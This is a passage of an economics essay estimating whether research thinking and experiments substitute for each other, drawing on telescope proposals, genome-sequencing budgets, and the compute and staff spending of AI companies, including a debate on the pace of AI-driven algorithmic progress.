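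Making proposals quicker to write can also lengthen a queue without adding any good ideas. Suppose observing time is worth twenty weeks of work to an astronomer and a proposal takes two weeks to write. Applying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. If AI cuts the writing to half a week, that threshold falls to 2.5 per cent. Astronomers may then submit many weaker ideas that they already had but didn't think worth writing up. Oversubscription could double while the committee still chooses nearly the same observations as before.

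The extra proposals still take time to review. Webb's Cycle 5 review involved 550 scientists. *JWST Users Committee Meeting* (Cowing, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the telescope's users committee heard options for scaling up the review to handle the larger number of proposals. If overworked reviewers make more mistakes, weak proposals have a better chance of being accepted, which gives astronomers another reason to submit them.

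### Have AI writing tools raised the number of proposals?

The Webb figures show little sign of a large effect so far. Proposals rose by 37 per cent between the first two cycles, before AI writing tools were in wide use. They then rose by an average of 22 per cent per cycle up to Cycle 4, and by 23 per cent in Cycle 5. If AI had suddenly made it much easier to apply, we would expect growth to speed up. However, interest in the telescope may have been levelling off, with AI making up the difference.

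Most of the latest increase in proposals came from new applicants. According to Gizmodo, the number of scientists leading Webb proposals rose by almost 17 per cent in Cycle 5, so proposals per leader rose by only about 5 or 6 per cent. AI may have helped some newcomers, especially those who don't write easily in English. But astronomers had also become more familiar with what Webb could do, and the average request grew by about 6 per cent, which a writing tool wouldn't obviously cause.

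Hubble's users have the same AI tools as Webb's, but its latest cycle, with a deadline in April 2026, drew only about 50 more proposals than the previous one, an increase of 6 per cent. Lower research funding may have discouraged some applicants. Even so, the gap between the two telescopes suggests that Webb's growth owes more to demand for Webb in particular than to AI making proposals easier to write.

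STScI is nevertheless worried about AI. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warn astronomers that submitting more proposals does not improve their chances. They add, as an anecdote, that the people who submitted the most proposals in Cycle 5 won no telescope time. Applicants must declare any use of generative AI, and STScI does not accept invented references. It disqualified 75 proposals (2.6 per cent) for breaking its various rules, about the same proportion as in earlier cycles.

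Medical research offers more direct evidence of mass applications. On 17 July 2025, NIH announced a limit on how many applications each lead researcher could submit. In its Federal Register notice (2025), NIH wrote that some researchers had been submitting large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI, and that this could unfairly strain the review system. According to the copy of the notice on FR Tracker, AI tools had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40.

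Since 25 September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications per lead researcher in a calendar year, counting new projects, renewals, resubmissions and revisions. Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals* lists exceptions for training and conference grants. NIH says relatively few researchers averaged more than six a year, so the cap mainly stops extreme cases and would not prevent a general increase. If 10,000 researchers each went from two applications a year to four, they would all be within the cap, but NIH would have 20,000 more applications to review.

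## DNA sequencing, where the experiment became cheap

Accelerators and telescopes cost more with each generation, but the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022. A genome is all of an organism's DNA, and sequencing it means working out the order of its chemical units, called bases. The human genome has about 3 billion bases.

Sequencing, like the company accounts, tests the hypothesis in reverse, because the experiment became far cheaper while the people who analyse the results did not. If the two inputs are complements, laboratories should have spent a growing share of their money on analysis. The few measured budgets suggest a modest shift in that direction, with σ probably somewhat below 1. But the estimate depends heavily on what counts as analysis, and the best-known figure for the cost of analysis was a round number that was not calculated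 from anything.

### The cost of a genome since 2001

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracks costs at the sequencing centres it funds. It can only estimate the cost of the Human Genome Project, the international effort that produced the first human sequence. The project spent about $300 million on a draft, completed in 2000, and another $150 million on a finished version by 2003. Including mapping and other preparation, that first genome cost somewhere between $500 million and $1 billion. The often-quoted figure of $3 billion also covers studies of mice and yeast, new technology and work on ethics, according to the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*.

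The later figures below also come from NHGRI. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) quotes the 2008 value, and Komadina's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* gives the first and last.

| Date | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million |
| 2003 | about $50 million |
| 2006 | about $14 million |
| 2008 | $340,000 |
| Mid-2015 | just above $4,000 |
| Late 2015 | below $1,500 |
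| 2022 | $525 |

The series in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* runs from September 2001 to May 2022, and Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* also stops in 2022. Between those dates in 2001 and 2022, the cost fell about 180,000-fold. If it had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have fallen about 1,300-fold.

Most of the difference came from new machines. Until late 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, which reads stretches of 500 to 600 bases. In January 2008 they switched to machines that read huge numbers of much shorter fragments at once. Software then matches the fragments to the reference sequence from the Human Genome Project, so nobody has to assemble each new genome from scratch. Muir and colleagues point out that the new machines cost more to buy but much less to run per sample, which encouraged laboratories to process as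 many samples as possible.

The cost of sequencing fell more per base than per genome. In its notes on the series, NHGRI assumes that a Sanger machine has to read each part of the genome six times on average, and a machine that reads short fragments thirty times. Sequencing a genome in 2022 therefore took five times as much raw reading as in 2001, and the cost per base fell about 900,000-fold.

NHGRI's cost figures include labour, reagents, machines, overheads and initial data processing. They exclude matching DNA fragments to the reference genome, identifying variants (places where a person's DNA differs from the reference) and interpreting them. The figures therefore measure the cost of the experiment fairly well, but they don't show how much laboratories spend on analysis.

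Companies have since announced lower prices. Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, claimed a $200 genome as of 2024, according to Front Line Genomics, and *Multi-Omics Profiling for Health* attributes a $100 genome in 2022 to Illumina's competitor Ultima Genomics. NHGRI warns that companies differ in what they count and that a price can be above or below the actual cost, so these figures can't be added to the series as later data points.

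### Early estimates of the cost of analysis

As sequencing became cheaper, geneticists began to worry about the cost of the people needed to analyze the results. *The complete costs of genome sequencing* (Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) quotes a phrase from 2010, "the $1000 genome and the $100,000 analysis". Diagnosing one patient from a genome could take geneticists, programmers, pathologists and physicians, and their time does not get cheaper when the machines improve.

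*The real cost of sequencing* (Sboner et al., 2011), the predecessor of the Muir paper, estimated the cost of each step for one human genome.

| Activity | Cost in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Collecting the sample and designing the experiment | from about $100 |
| Preparing and sequencing the DNA | about $6,500 |
| Storing the data and matching it to the reference | about $40 |
| Identifying variants | under $75 |
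| Further analysis | over $100,000 |

At face value, sequencing was only about 6 per cent of the total, but the entries differ greatly in quality. The sequencing cost came from a cancer research centre's figures, and the computing costs came from Amazon's price list of July 2011. Sboner and colleagues gave no calculation for the $100,000 and used the same figure for a different experiment, one that measures which genes are active. It is roughly three months' pay for four people earning $100,000 a year, so it looks like the cost of a small research project.

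A project can spread the cost of analysis over many genomes. Sequencing one person takes 6 per cent of the money. If the team sequences a hundred people at the same prices and still needs only three months of analysis, it spends $650,000 on sequencing, or about 87 per cent of the total.

The 2011 paper also included a chart illustrating, without forecasting from data, how the shares might change between 2000, 2010 and 2020. Sequencing's share shrank, while the shares for sample collection and further analysis grew. A reader asked the Yale laboratory behind both papers whether the 2020 shares had turned out to be right, on a question-and-answer page titled *The real cost of sequencing* (Gerstein Lab, 2022). The laboratory replied with links to two papers but gave no new figure.

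Muir and colleagues divided the cost of sequencing projects into labour, reagents and supplies, machines, and overheads. They acknowledge that such breakdowns generally leave out analysis, apart from basic processing and initial storage. Experiments therefore make up close to 100 per cent of the costs counted, however much laboratories spend on thinking. They argue that analysis will take a growing share, because a laboratory can spread the cost of a sequencing machine over more samples but has to pay for more computing with each one. It also can't upgrade an analyst to handle more data, as it can a machine. This is a good argument about costs in 2016, but it assumes that software won't take over the analyst's work.

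Accounting rules can also make analysis look more expensive. Muir and colleagues note that American universities usually charge no overhead on large computers but do charge it on cloud computing. At a 50 per cent overhead rate, a $10,000 server costs a grant $10,000, while $10,000 of cloud computing costs it $15,000.

A post on a genomics blog, ddgenome's *The cost of doing sequencing* (2010), gave a much lower estimate of about $2,300 with overhead, a tenth of the cost of producing the data. This covered computing time, $1,000 of disk space, and two weeks in which an analyst and a developer each spent a tenth of their time on the genome. The $2,300 and $100,000 estimates differ mostly because they describe work with different purposes. ddgenome's *Congratulations on reaching the 1000 genome* (2012) argued that people who quoted the higher figure were confusing research with clinical analysis.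 A cancer researcher may spend months looking for a new mechanism, while a hospital mostly checks a patient's DNA for variants that researchers already understand.

### Measured costs in hospitals

Schwarze and colleagues measured the cost of every step in a National Health Service laboratory in Oxford between June 2016 and December 2017. They asked staff how long each task took and added the cost of more than 200 kinds of supplies and equipment. A cancer case involved two samples, one from the tumour and one from healthy tissue. A rare disease case usually involved three, from the patient and both parents, because the parents' DNA helps rule out harmless variants.

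*Continuing the sequence*, a study of rare diseases in Scotland, also covered families of three. It used the prices that outside organisations charged for sequencing, analysis and storage. The Oxford shares below exclude overheads, and the last row for Scotland is what remains after the other items.

| Share of cost | Cancer, Oxford | Rare disease, Oxford | Rare disease, Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
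| Recruitment, consent and clinical description | not counted | not counted | 4% |
| Preparing samples | 7% | 8% | 3% |
| Sequencing | 76% | 79% | 46% |
| Data analysis and interpretation | 12% | 7% | 30% |
| Data storage | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Reporting, variant checks and other later steps | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| **Total per case** | £5,701 | £5,875 | £6,625 |

Eight years after the switch to the new machines, sequencing in Oxford still cost several times as much as analysis. Chemicals and other supplies alone made up about 70 per cent of the budget. A scientist spent 15 hours analysing each cancer case and 12 hours analysing each rare disease case, but that time cost only £407 and £313 respectively.

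Scotland's analysis share was about four times as high for the same kind of patient. Some of the difference may come from different work, but an outside organisation's charge can also reflect its overheads, equipment and pricing decisions. *Estimating the costs of genomic sequencing in cancer control* warns that nearly all of its figures are commercial prices in a market with little competition. Similarly, if a manufacturer keeps the price of its sequencing chemicals high, the experimental share stays high, so that share reflects market power as well as science.

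Underused machines also raise the experimental share of cost. If the Oxford laboratory had processed 100 samples a year instead of 399, each rare disease case would have cost 53 per cent more. Nearly all the increase would have come from equipment, raising laboratory work's share of the cost from 88 to about 92 per cent.

Sequencing is also only one part of the experiment. *Microcosting Study of Genomic Profiling for Precision Cancer Medicine* found that preparing the DNA was the most expensive step, at 34 per cent of the total, in a Norwegian programme that tests tumours for cancer treatment. Suppose a brain tissue sample costs $1,000 to obtain and $10,000 to sequence. If sequencing becomes twenty times cheaper, the cost of the whole experiment falls only about sevenfold, from $11,000 to $1,500. Researchers who use the sequencing price alone will overestimate how much cheaper their experiments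 have become.

### An estimate of σ from 2010 and 2016–17

The 2010 blog estimate and the Oxford study are the most comparable pair of budgets, though the first is one person's calculation and the second a measurement in another country. In the 2010 estimate, laboratory work cost $10 for every dollar of analysis, an experimental share of 91 per cent. In the Oxford study, it cost 7.1 times as much as analysis, reporting and storage combined for rare diseases and 4.9 times as much for cancer, or shares of 88 and 83 per cent.

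Both sources also give prices. Laboratory work on one genome cost about $23,000 in 2010. In a rare disease case in Oxford it cost about £1,720, or $2,110 at the study's exchange rate. An hour of an analyst's time cost about $30 in 2010 and $32 in Oxford, so laboratory work became about twelve times cheaper relative to analysts' time. That fall would have cut an experimental share of 91 per cent to 45 per cent if σ were 0 and to 74 per cent if σ were 0.5, but the actual drop was much smaller.

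The inversion formula gives the values below. The third column uses prices alone. The fourth also assumes that better software let an analyst do three times as much useful work in an hour, so the relative price falls only fourfold. The Scottish row uses that study's own sequencing price, which implies an eighteenfold fall (sixfold in the last column).

| Later budget | Laboratory cost per unit of analysis cost | σ from prices alone | σ if analysts became three times as productive |
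|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease, Oxford | 7.1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Rare disease, Oxford, without reporting | 10.8 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Cancer, Oxford | 4.9 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Cancer, Oxford, without reporting | 6.7 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Rare disease, Scotland, without later steps | 1.3 | 0.29 | −0.14 (impossible) |

Most of these estimates of σ are below 1, which suggests that thinking and experiments are complements. But for rare diseases in Oxford, leaving out the £248 for report writing raises σ above 1. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, because the 2010 estimate covered only running the software, not patient reports or clinical interpretation. Removing clinical interpretation from the Oxford figures as well would raise σ further.

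The choice of starting point matters even more. If we start with the 2011 table and its $100,000 of analysis, the experimental share rises from 6 per cent to 88 per cent while sequencing gets cheaper. This gives a σ of about 5, which would make thinking and experiments very strong substitutes. More likely, σ is this high because the calculation compares a research project with a hospital test.

### More genomes for the same money

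Cheap sequencing led laboratories to do much more of it. Muir and colleagues report that the Sequence Read Archive, a public database created in 2007, held almost four petabases (4 million billion bases) by early 2016. That is about as much raw data as sequencing 44,000 human genomes would produce, although the archive covers many species. Laboratories had also found nearly 150 uses for Illumina's technology, including experiments that show how DNA folds or which proteins attach to it.

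Between 2008 and 2015 the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 80-fold, so total spending on sequencing fell only if volume grew by less than that. The archive was new in 2008, so its contents almost certainly grew by much more than 80-fold, though they are an imperfect guide to volume because researchers don't deposit everything they sequence. Some of the growth also replaced other experiments. Muir and colleagues show that NIH funding for projects involving microarrays, an older way of measuring genes, declined as funding for sequencing rose.

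Higher volume alone doesn't show whether thinking and experiments are complements. Suppose a laboratory sequences 10 genomes at $10,000 each and spends $500 on analysing each one. The price of sequencing then falls to $1,000, and the laboratory sequences 100 genomes for the same $100,000. If each genome still needs $500 of analysis, the analysis bill rises from $5,000 to $50,000 and the experimental share falls from 95 to 67 per cent, so σ is 0. If the analysts instead learn to handle ten times as many genomes in the same hours, their bill stays at $5,000 and the share stays at 95 per cent, so σ is 1.

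Once a laboratory has deposited its sequences in a public database, other researchers can download them for free and spend all their money on analysis. The original project's budget doesn't include that work, so project budgets may understate how far spending across the field has moved towards analysis. Muir and colleagues found that American universities were hiring more bioinformatics faculty, which fits such a shift, but job counts don't measure its size.

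### AI analysis and follow-up experiments

The Oxford and Scottish budgets predate today's AI systems, so they can't show how AI has changed the share spent on analysis. But the Oxford figures can be used to estimate the most it could save. Analysis and reporting cost £561 in staff time per rare disease case and £664 per cancer case. If AI did all of this work for free, the laboratory would save 10 to 12 per cent of its costs before overheads. Laboratory work would then make up 97 per cent of the remaining costs for rare diseases and 94 per cent for cancer.

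That assumes the laboratory uses AI only to do the same analysis more cheaply. It could also use AI to do more analysis, especially when it finds no known harmful variant. Scientists then have to search the rest of the patient's DNA and sometimes test a suspicious variant in cells or animals, which can take months. Schwarze and colleagues left these investigations out of their main figures because they vary so much from case to case. The Scottish study assumed that classifying a variant would require no extra tests, and variant checks and other later steps took at most 8 per cent of its budget. *Assessing the Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of Genomic Sequencing* also describes the cost of following up results as uncertain. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether follow-up experiments now take a larger share of spending.

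AI could move that share either way. The Scottish team interpreted an average of four variants per family, all in the parts of DNA that code for proteins. Suppose a laboratory test of one variant costs £1,000 and the team would otherwise test all four. If an AI model reliably rules out three of them, testing falls from £4,000 to £1,000, and thinking has replaced experiments. But the same model might make it practical to search the other 98 per cent or so of the genome. If this turns up 20 plausible variants and the model rules out 12, testing the other eight costs £8,000. The team may solve more cases, but it spends twice as much on experiments as it did without the model.

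## Staff and computing in the budgets of AI companies

AI companies do most of their experiments on computers. As computing became much cheaper over the years, they spent a larger share of their money on it, and several now spend two to seven times as much on computing for research and development as on staff. Hospital laboratories, by contrast, shifted a little of their spending towards analysis when sequencing became much cheaper.

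A rising share of spending on computing is a sign that thinking and experiments are substitutes if an experiment is simply an amount of computing, but complements if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest model. Company accounts aren't enough to determine which description is right, and they are becoming harder to use because AI agents now do part of the thinking on the same chips that run the experiments.

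### What an AI company buys

Suppose a researcher thinks a language model would learn more if it saw its training data in a different order. She trains ten small models, five in each order, and compares them. If the new order helps, she tries it on one larger model, and the company may then use it to train its next release. The chip time for the eleven test models is research compute, which is experimental input. Her own time is cognitive input. If an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) writes her code or reads her results, its chip time is also cognitive input.

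The company also pays for the final training run and for serving (running the finished model for customers). Serving isn't research, and the final training run mostly makes the product, although researchers learn from it too. Company accounts usually give at most one figure for R&D computing, which combines research compute, final training runs and often the company's own agents.

Final training runs are a small part of that figure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that they made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing in 2024. The share was 12.3 per cent for Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data, meaning training material generated by other models.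 These percentages have wide margins of error because Denain and Wu had to assume how fully the companies used their chips and what an hour on each chip cost. One model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million.

### Computing against staff

The figures for OpenAI come from documents that investors saw in September 2024 and that journalists later reported on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the company's computing bill for that year into $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and a $1 billion charge for research computing. OpenAI had spread the cost of research computing over several years. Epoch AI assumes it was two years, which would mean that the company spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024, and $5 billion on training and research computing together.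 Its salaries were reportedly about $700 million.

MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts, from which Epoch AI took their figures below. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion of this on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on serving free users, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and its own use of its Claude models. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* gives staff costs of $4.8 billion for the first nine months of the year and $1.711 billion for the third quarter, so staff cost about $3.1 billion in the first half.

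| Company and period | R&D computing ($ million) | Serving ($ million) | Staff ($ million) | R&D computing as a share of R&D computing plus staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 1,800 | about 700 | 88% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 75% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 72% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least 5,930 | 2,380 | about 3,090 | 66% |

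The staff column includes salespeople and administrators for at least three of the companies, so computing's share of research spending is probably higher than the last column suggests. OpenAI's share, however, is probably too high because its salaries leave out stock. Denain and Wu give MiniMax a computing bill of $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025. This is almost the same as the bill in the table, which covers a different period, so one of the two periods may be wrong.

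Stock-based pay matters even more here than in the national accounts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports $2.2 billion of it in the first half of 2026, which is about 70 per cent of the staff bill. Excluding it raises computing's share at Anthropic from 66 to 87 per cent. The company has also granted staff restricted stock that it will not record as a cost until its shares are listed. If the listing had taken place on 30 June, Anthropic would have recorded another $2.9 billion. Adding that full amount to the half-year's staff bill lowers computing's share to 50 per cent, which is too low because staff earned some of this stock in earlier periods.

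Estimates from press reports can also be far off on staff costs. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI estimated that the company had spent $6.8 billion on computing and $2.9 billion on everything else in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33 billion for computing out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. The computing estimate was 7 per cent too low, but the company spent $5.3 billion on everything else, nearly twice the estimate.

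DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported its total spending on staff in its accounts for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI did the same for 2016 to 2018, when it was a non-profit. Whitfill and Wu divided these totals by the number of employees to get average pay, and estimated computing separately.

### Two estimates of σ from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu's study gives the only direct estimate of σ for AI companies so far. It covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, each through 2024. That makes 25 company-years, though the main regressions have 27 observations.

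Let K be a company's research compute, L its number of employees, w their average pay and p the price of a unit of computing. If the company keeps its costs down, the spending rule for a CES function gives

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

A regression can then estimate σ as the percentage rise in computing per employee that goes with a 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu let the constant differ between companies, in case some are always more productive, and estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, when computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, a company uses about 380 times as much of it per employee, so its spending on computing relative to staff rises 38-fold.

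Their other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of computing. Let T be the computing that goes into training the company's models in a given year. Research compute is then enough for K/T experiments of full size. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, it is enough for a thousand times as many. So the number of near-frontier experiments is N = x · K/T, where x is the gain from working at smaller scale, and the price of each one is pT/x. Putting N and its price into the same rule and rearranging gives

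ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln T

When the regression also includes training compute, the estimated σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace near-frontier experiments at all.

| Data or method | σ, counting computing | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
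| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of calculating the price of computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A general advance in AI research could raise researchers' pay by making them more valuable and also help them use more computing, without either change causing the other. For the last row, Whitfill and Wu therefore re-estimated σ using only the part of relative prices that follows local skilled wages, which an AI company hardly influences.

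Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but 0.89 is below one, which indicates complements rather than substitutes. The data are also rough. Headcounts include everyone in the company, much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites, and they had to guess which chips each company was using in each year. Allowing for these errors gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for computing and −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. With data from 2020 on, the range for computing is 0.2 to 2.7, which is consistent with either complements or substitutes.

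### One budget, two prices

Both versions use the same budgets. They disagree because computing became cheaper relative to pay while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

At an imaginary AI company, computing rises from 20 to 67 per cent of the research budget. The ratio of computing to staff spending therefore rises eightfold, from a quarter to two. Over the same period, computing becomes 20 times cheaper relative to pay, and the amount of computing required for the company's largest model grows 1,000-fold. The value of σ depends on how much larger a useful test run has to be at the end of the period than at the start.

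| Computing needed for a useful test | Price of a test relative to pay | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 20 times lower | 1.69 |
| 5 times as much | 4 times lower | 2.5 |
| 20 times as much | Unchanged | No answer |
| 160 times as much | 8 times higher | 0 |
| 1,000 times as much | 50 times higher | 0.47 |

Staff and computing look like substitutes if the size of a useful test grows more slowly than computing gets cheaper, and like complements if it grows much faster. If it grows between 20 and 160 times, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is negative, so something besides prices would have to explain the budgets. Researchers might determine which case applies by recording the sizes of their test runs and how well small runs predicted the results of large ones.

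### Research compute as a third of training compute

The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a deeper problem, which is that companies don't publish their research compute year by year. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables and warn that it could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

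If K is always T/3, the number of near-frontier experiments is always x/3. This assumption prevents the number from falling when experiments become more expensive, which makes it look as if nothing can replace them. Only a change in the number of employees can then change the ratio of experiments to employees. Suppose the price of a frontier-sized experiment rises 1,000-fold relative to pay while staff numbers grow tenfold. With the number of experiments fixed, experiments per employee fall tenfold and σ is 1/3. σ would be 2/3 if the number of experiments had actually fallen tenfold, and zero if it had risen tenfold.

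Training compute is on both sides of the regression, as K (after dividing by three) on the left and as T on the right. Holding T constant therefore holds K constant too, so the estimate of σ depends entirely on whether headcount moved with relative prices. A σ of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, a 1 per cent rise in relative pay went with 0.1 per cent more staff. Whitfill and Wu note that if the simpler version were right, adding training compute should not change the estimate of σ. A change in the estimate can't count against the simpler version here, because adding T amounts to adding the outcome itself.

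The ratio of one third comes from reports that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research and $3 billion on training in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown shows that it is too low for two reasons. The $1 billion is a charge spread over several years, and Epoch AI assumes that the real research spending was $2 billion, which makes the ratio two to three. More importantly, most of the $3 billion didn't go into training released models. Whitfill and Wu measure training compute from the models that companies announced, and for OpenAI in 2024 those account for about $480 million of the $5 billion total. The other $4.5 billion is more than nine times the spending on final runs, so one third is too low by a factor of about 28. The corresponding ratio is about seven for Z.ai and between three and four for MiniMax. These ratios compare spending, and the ratios of computation actually performed are probably lower,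 because chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates are unaffected, because the constant in the equation absorbs the error. But a ratio that drifts as computing gets cheaper would distort both estimates. The little evidence on drift is mixed. If training runs grew faster than the supply of computing inside these companies, as Forethought says they did worldwide, near-frontier experiments became scarcer and the second estimate of σ is too low. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total computing grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, close to the four- to fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs. On those figures, the ratio hardly changed in recent years.

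### Why companies kept buying more computing

A low elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and raw computing is hard to reconcile with the history of the AI industry. If σ were low, the share of their budgets that AI companies spend on chips should have fallen as computing got cheaper.

As a rough guess, computing for AI experiments has grown 100-million-fold and the research workforce 3,000-fold since 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. If σ were 0.7, as in manufacturing, a computing share that started at half of the budget would have fallen to about 1 per cent by now, and additional chips would be nearly worthless. But the companies spend more on chips than on people and have contracted to buy many more chips.

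Measuring computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run answers this objection. If the largest models grow as fast as the supply of computing, a company has to buy far more computing just to run the same number of experiments. The share of its budget spent on computing can then rise even if σ is close to zero. On this measure, neither input has become thousands of times more plentiful than the other, which would explain why companies still compete for both.

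This answer handles another objection less well. If a company had OpenAI's computers, but its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's average one, it would surely make much slower progress. If speeding these people up to normal human speed would help a great deal, it would be an odd coincidence if speeding them up further hardly helped.

A defender of low σ can reply that the slow company would have more computing than its staff could use, whereas researchers at real companies constantly ask for more. This would mean that real companies happen to be near the point where a lack of experiments starts to hold them back. But even the slow researchers could use extra chips, for example by letting a program try thousands of designs automatically or by running every test at full size. Experiments therefore seem able to replace some thinking, which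 counts against a very low σ.

The CES function may also be the wrong form for this question, because a σ below 1 limits the gains from increasing either thinking or computing while the other stays fixed. Perhaps extra computing always helps, while extra thinking helps only until researchers have designed their experiments as well as anyone can. Budgets from a period of growing computing would then look like evidence of substitution, even though the gains from adding much more thinking alone would still be limited.

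### Better algorithms and the number of experiments

The argument over σ became heated because it affects whether AI could rapidly improve itself on existing chips. Whitfill and Wu write the speed at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the CES function of research compute and thinking, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Once AI can do all of the researchers' thinking, L grows with A, because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

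If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is above 1, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider possible on the existing evidence. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of research compute limits F, and growth is explosive only when φ alone is above 1. They find that implausible because growth would then have been explosive even with a constant number of human researchers.

In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson objects that the limiting input is the number of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips. Both inputs therefore grow in proportion to A, and so does F. On this view, the condition for explosive growth is φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ, so complementarity doesn't stop the acceleration.

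The conclusion depends on experiments and AI thinking becoming cheaper at about the same rate. Experiments consist largely of training models, while AI researchers are models that are already trained, and an improvement in training models needn't improve running them, or the reverse. When σ is below 1, the input that improves more slowly limits the pace of research.

Counting near-frontier experiments also weakens the objection. Better algorithms make test runs and the largest training run more effective in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. A company could run more of them if it stopped enlarging its best model and used each improvement to train an equally good one with less computing. It could do this for a while, though perhaps at some commercial cost.

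Davidson's argument also changes the estimate of σ from past budgets. If better algorithms made experiments cheaper, the fall in the price of computing understates the fall in the price of experiments. Suppose computing became ten times cheaper relative to pay over ten years, and the computing needed for a given result also halved every eight months. Experiments then became about 330,000 times cheaper. The number of experiments also grew more than the amount of computing did, so an estimated σ of 2.58 falls to about 1.3. Adding the same large improvement to both price and quantity always pulls σ towards one.

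Davidson has further reasons to expect a σ close to one. AI researchers might improve their systems in several ways that need few large experiments, such as better training data or better software around an existing model, and only one of these has to work. To show the possible benefit of cleverer thinking, he also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best. The median answer was six times.

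He still takes the bottleneck seriously. He calculates that, for σ between about 0.83 and 1, limited computing would matter little until the supply of thinking had grown roughly 100,000-fold, but a lot after that. Even with the bottleneck, he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that companies could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year without more hardware.

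### When the thinking runs on the same chips

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the thinking before 2025, and they repeat the analysis without 2024 because that year is a borderline case. The assumption let them treat all pay as cognitive input and all research compute as experimental. With agents, the computing share is

experimental share + (1 − experimental share) × agents' share of spending on thinking

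Suppose a company spends 60 per cent of its research budget on experiments and the rest on people. Agents then make thinking ten times cheaper and account for three quarters of the spending on it.

| σ | True experimental share | Computing share |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 96% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 83% |

The computing share rises steeply in all three cases, even when the share spent on experiments falls by nearly half. With a σ of 1.5, it rises once agents account for more than about 41 per cent of spending on thinking. If agents did all the thinking, computing would take up the whole budget for any value of σ.

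Relative prices also become harder to find. If a task takes an agent h chip-hours and an experiment takes m, the price of the experiment relative to the task is m/h. The price of a chip-hour cancels out, so the ratio changes only with efficiency, and the chip prices that economists have used until now no longer help. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40 per cent less per task than its predecessor. If the chip-hours that the company's own agents need per task fell by as much, an experiment of fixed size became 1.67 times as expensive relative to a task. With a σ of 0.5, spending on experiments relative to agents would then rise by 29 per cent.

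Dividing the computing into training and inference (running a trained model) doesn't separate experiments from thinking either. A researcher who tests a new model on a set of problems is running an experiment that uses only inference. Training by trial and error, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, also consists largely of inference. When an AI agent reads the results of the test or the training, it uses inference for thinking, possibly on the same machine.

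### Agents and pay in 2026

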